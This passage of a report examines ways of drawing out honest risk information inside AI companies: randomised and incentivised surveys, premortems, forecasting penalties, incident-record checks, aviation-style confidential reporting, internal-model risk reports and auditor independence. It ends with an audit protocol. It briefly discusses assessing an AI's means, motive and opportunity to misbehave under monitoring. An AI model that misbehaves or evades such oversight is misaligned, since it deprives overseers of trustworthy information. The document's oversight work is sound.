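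The promise led more people to admit to some practices. The share who said they had presented an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. The share who said they had stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted rose from 16% to 23%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, although so few people admitted it that this could be chance. The promise made little difference for practices that most people considered defensible, as one would expect if people had less reason to hide them.

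Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that several questions were ambiguous. For example, almost any honest researcher would have to admit to leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper, since journals have no room for them all. They also pointed out that the share of researchers who have ever done something doesn't show how often they do it. If 60% of researchers have done it, each in 10% of their studies, it affects only 6% of studies. When they reworded the questions and asked 1,138 German psychologists how often they did these things, the estimates were far lower.

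That criticism is right about how common the practices are. It doesn't undermine the comparison between the two groups in 2012, because both answered the same questions. But the comparison may not show that Prelec's formula works. The team gave respondents a link to the paper behind the formula without explaining the details, so most respondents probably took it on trust that honesty would be rewarded. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it slightly but robustly improves accuracy. There is much less evidence for the formula itself. After reviewing more than 25 schemes of this kind, Lehmann concludes that businesses shouldn't adopt them yet.

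The promise is also only partly true, since honesty is certain to earn the most only if everyone else is honest and several other assumptions hold. People can sometimes earn as much by agreeing on a false answer. In an experiment with a related scheme, participants who played repeatedly soon learned to do this, and their reports were less truthful than those of people paid a flat fee. The original truth serum needs a large group. Later versions can work with three people, but three colleagues can easily agree on their answers.

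The most serious problem for an AI company is that these schemes assume respondents care only about the reward. An engineer also cares what the company does with her answer. If a complaint would cost her $100,000 on average, as in the earlier example about shares, a small prize for honesty won't persuade her to complain.

A simpler lesson from the 2012 research is to ask how often something happened rather than whether it did. In a side experiment with 133 people at a conference, those who could answer "once or twice" admitted to about six of 25 practices, compared with fewer than four for those who could only answer yes or no.

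### Imagining that the launch has already failed

A premortem is meant for people who are too comfortable with a plan. Collins's *The premortem* describes the procedure Gary Klein set out in 2007. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons on their own, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. Each person then reads out one reason at a time until the team has recorded them all, and the manager uses the list to improve the plan.

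In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it.

The evidence for premortems is promising but limited. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins notes that the 1989 experiment behind this claim found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but did not assess the quality of those reasons. In a 2010 experiment, 178 students evaluated a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident.

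Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo, a scenario based on a real project. A panel of senior academics scored the results. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting serious risks that people on the real project had missed. In another experiment, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem, and they took no longer to plan.

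Reports from actual workplaces are also positive but harder to interpret. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique far better at drawing out risks. The review was part of a write-up of premortems as a best practice, so it is not entirely neutral.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports experiments with 2,345 people who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made them less overconfident, but they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Executives at an AI company might write that a competitor forced them to launch. The facilitator could ask everyone for at least two causes that people in the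 room control, and assign someone to deal with each.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that news of a premortem in government may reach the press and undermine support for a strategy, so they held theirs "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". The secrecy probably makes people more candid, but without a record nobody can later check whether the group acted on what it heard. A company could list the risks and the person responsible for managing each one, without recording who raised them.

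### Written estimates and bets

People should write down their estimates before a launch meeting starts. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland, several times each. Students who saw other people's answers gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. In the Delphi method, people write estimates anonymously, see a summary of all the answers and revise their own. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one.

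A company can also give people a reason to write what they believe. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that her team closed an incident with the wrong cause. The company will penalise her by the square of the gap between her estimate and the truth, which is 1 if the cause was wrong and 0 if it was right. If she reports 30%, her expected penalty is

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

Suppose a company asks an employee how likely it is that reopening a closed incident would reveal a missed problem. It then reopens the incident and penalises her by the squared difference between her estimate and the result, counted as 1 if there was a problem and 0 if there wasn't. If she believes the probability is 30% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she reports 10% to please her manager, it rises to 0.25. The company can ask about 100 closed incidents and reopen only five at random,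 and she still does best by answering honestly, as long as the penalty matters more to her than her manager's approval.

In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if something happens, such as a project finishing on time, and the price serves as a forecast. In the 1990s, a market at Siemens in Austria predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the official planning tools still indicated it could be met. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a materials company. At all three, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than the experts', with an average squared error up to 25% lower. But prices at Google were too optimistic, so a market doesn't necessarily correct a belief that most employees share.

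Prediction markets are least useful for the worst risks. As Lehmann explains, an employee who will be paid only if the firm survives has every reason to predict that it will. Bets on a global catastrophe have the same problem. A company would do better with a market on something it can check soon, such as whether more than 50 incidents will have been open for over a month as of 31 March. It should bar anyone who can close those incidents from trading.

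### Checking accounts against records

An interviewer who asks how many incidents are open, as well as how many are opened and closed over a period, can check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose an AI company had 300 open incidents at the start of January. By the end of June it had opened 2,600 more and closed 2,500, so 400 should be open. If the tracker shows only 310, then 90 are unaccounted for. Somebody may have merged duplicates, which is harmless, but they may also have relabelled incidents as "expected behaviour", which could be a problem.

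A manager should also look at how old the open incidents are, because the average time to close an incident leaves out those that are still open. If a team closes 90 out of 100 incidents within two days and never gets to the other ten, a dashboard showing that average will never show more than two days. The manager would learn much more from the ages of the ten oldest open incidents.

Two incomplete lists of incidents can even give an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Suppose staff report 40 incidents, an automated search of the logs finds 60, and 20 appear on both lists. The search found half of the incidents that staff reported. If it also found half of all the others, there were 120 in total:

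40 × 60 / 20 = 120.

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so if the estimated total of 120 is right, staff and software have both missed about 40. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The calculation assumes that staff and software find incidents independently. If both tend to find the obvious ones, the lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total will be higher than 120.

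A company's list of tests should record when each test was last run, on which model, and who can explain it. An auditor can then pick 20 recent incidents at random and ask which test should have caught each one. If no test could have caught 12 of them, the company has serious gaps in coverage, however long its list is. This check covers only dangers that have already appeared, so it can't replace thinking about new ones.

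### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

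Pilots also get some protection from the FAA. If a pilot breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve a crime or an accident, and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years. Without these limits, a reckless pilot could escape punishment every time by filing a report, but the limits also give the least protection to people with the most serious things to report. The FAA's promise doesn't bind airlines, so an airline may still discipline a pilot unless it has its own agreement not to.

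The system is good at finding kinds of danger but can't show how common they are, because reporting is voluntary. A pilot who wants protection is more likely to report a mistake that the FAA might discover anyway.

AI companies could have a similar system, but removing names would protect people less because perhaps only a few dozen people know about a particular failure in an unreleased model, whereas the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. The system's operator could wait until several companies had reported similar problems and publish only the common pattern, but would have to warn companies privately in the meantime to avoid the delay the system is meant to prevent.

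### Risk culture and internal models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions, and enough independence for the people who assess risks. Staff should know about the whistleblowing policy and face no retaliation for informing the authorities. The code also lists anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people actively use.

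The example about reporting channels is well chosen because it doesn't treat a lack of reports as good news, a mistake that Edmondson's hospital study warns against. The survey example is weaker because managers have a reason to encourage staff to say they feel comfortable once those answers count as evidence of compliance. The code would be stronger if it asked for an outside body to run garbled surveys, with the questions and response rates published alongside the results.

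New laws also require companies to report on risks from models that only their own staff use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require these reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but leave companies a lot of freedom over what to include. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard about it.

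Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover the threats of an AI misbehaving on its own and of an employee misusing one. For each threat, the company would describe means, motive and opportunity. For the AI, means covers what it can do, motive covers how it has behaved in tests and in use, and opportunity covers which systems it can reach and who is watching. Details about employees would go to regulators in confidence, since those details could help a malicious insider.

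This would get companies to disclose logs of misbehaviour as well as opinions about it. But the companies would still be reporting on themselves, and some of the proposed safeguards could make other kinds of elicitation harder. An engineer who knows her company is watching staff more closely for leaks may be less willing to talk to an auditor.

### What auditors need, and who pays them

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see inside the models, learn how the company divides its computing power, read its records and interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors could rule out any serious deception. The lowest level is about the best anyone does now, and the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for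 the leading companies, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on the company's word.

An auditor has a reason to please a company that pays it and can replace it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to payment. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement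 about whether an AI model is safe.

The six companies that made pledges to the White House will hire their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues call for alternatives to be explored urgently. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They further propose a body to audit the auditors.

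Even an independent audit can give a distorted picture if the organisation prepares for it. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations under audit put effort into being easy to audit, which doesn't necessarily mean they do their work well. An AI company might close old incidents the week before the auditors arrive, coach staff on the safety framework and offer its most articulate managers for interview. The auditors would then see the company's espoused theory rather than its usual practice.

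Auditors can make it harder for an organisation to stage what they see by choosing interviewees from the full staff list and picking incidents at random after they arrive. They can also sit in on an ordinary launch meeting rather than a presentation about one. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own measures and that a finding should lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true. For example, a clean audit in March is weak evidence about a model that the company retrained in May.

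### A protocol for a company of 3,000 people

An AI company with about 3,000 employees could combine these methods as follows:

1. The auditor copies the incident tracker, the list of tests and the launch approvals before staff know the dates of the audit, so that nobody can tidy them up.
2. An outside organisation surveys all staff with a few factual questions, such as how often in the past three months they knew of a safety problem that nobody recorded. Software changes two in every ten answers to "once or twice" or more. If 1,800 people reply and a fifth of them know of such a problem, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For a department with 100 replies it is about 12, so the organisation publishes nothing about smaller groups.
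3. The auditor interviews about 40 people. Half are a random sample, and the rest include contractors, people who have recently left and those who handle incidents. Everyone estimates how many incidents are open today and how many were open six months ago.
4. The auditor compares these estimates with the copied records, checks that the numbers of incidents opened and closed add up, and lists the oldest open cases. A separate search of the logs gives an estimate of how many incidents nobody has found.
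5. Before each major launch, everyone with a say in the decision writes down the chance of a few specific failures within three months. They then hold a premortem. Somebody who has never approved an exception to the safety standard reads out the original standard and every exception since.
6. Three months later, the company scores the written estimates against what happened.
7. The auditor sends the findings to the board and to managers at the same time. The company publishes the number and age of its open incidents, its test coverage and the survey results, and names a person and a date for each repair.

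The survey and the checks against records should be repeated every six months with the same questions. If staff report fewer problems each time while the oldest unresolved incidents keep getting older, staff have probably learned what to say.
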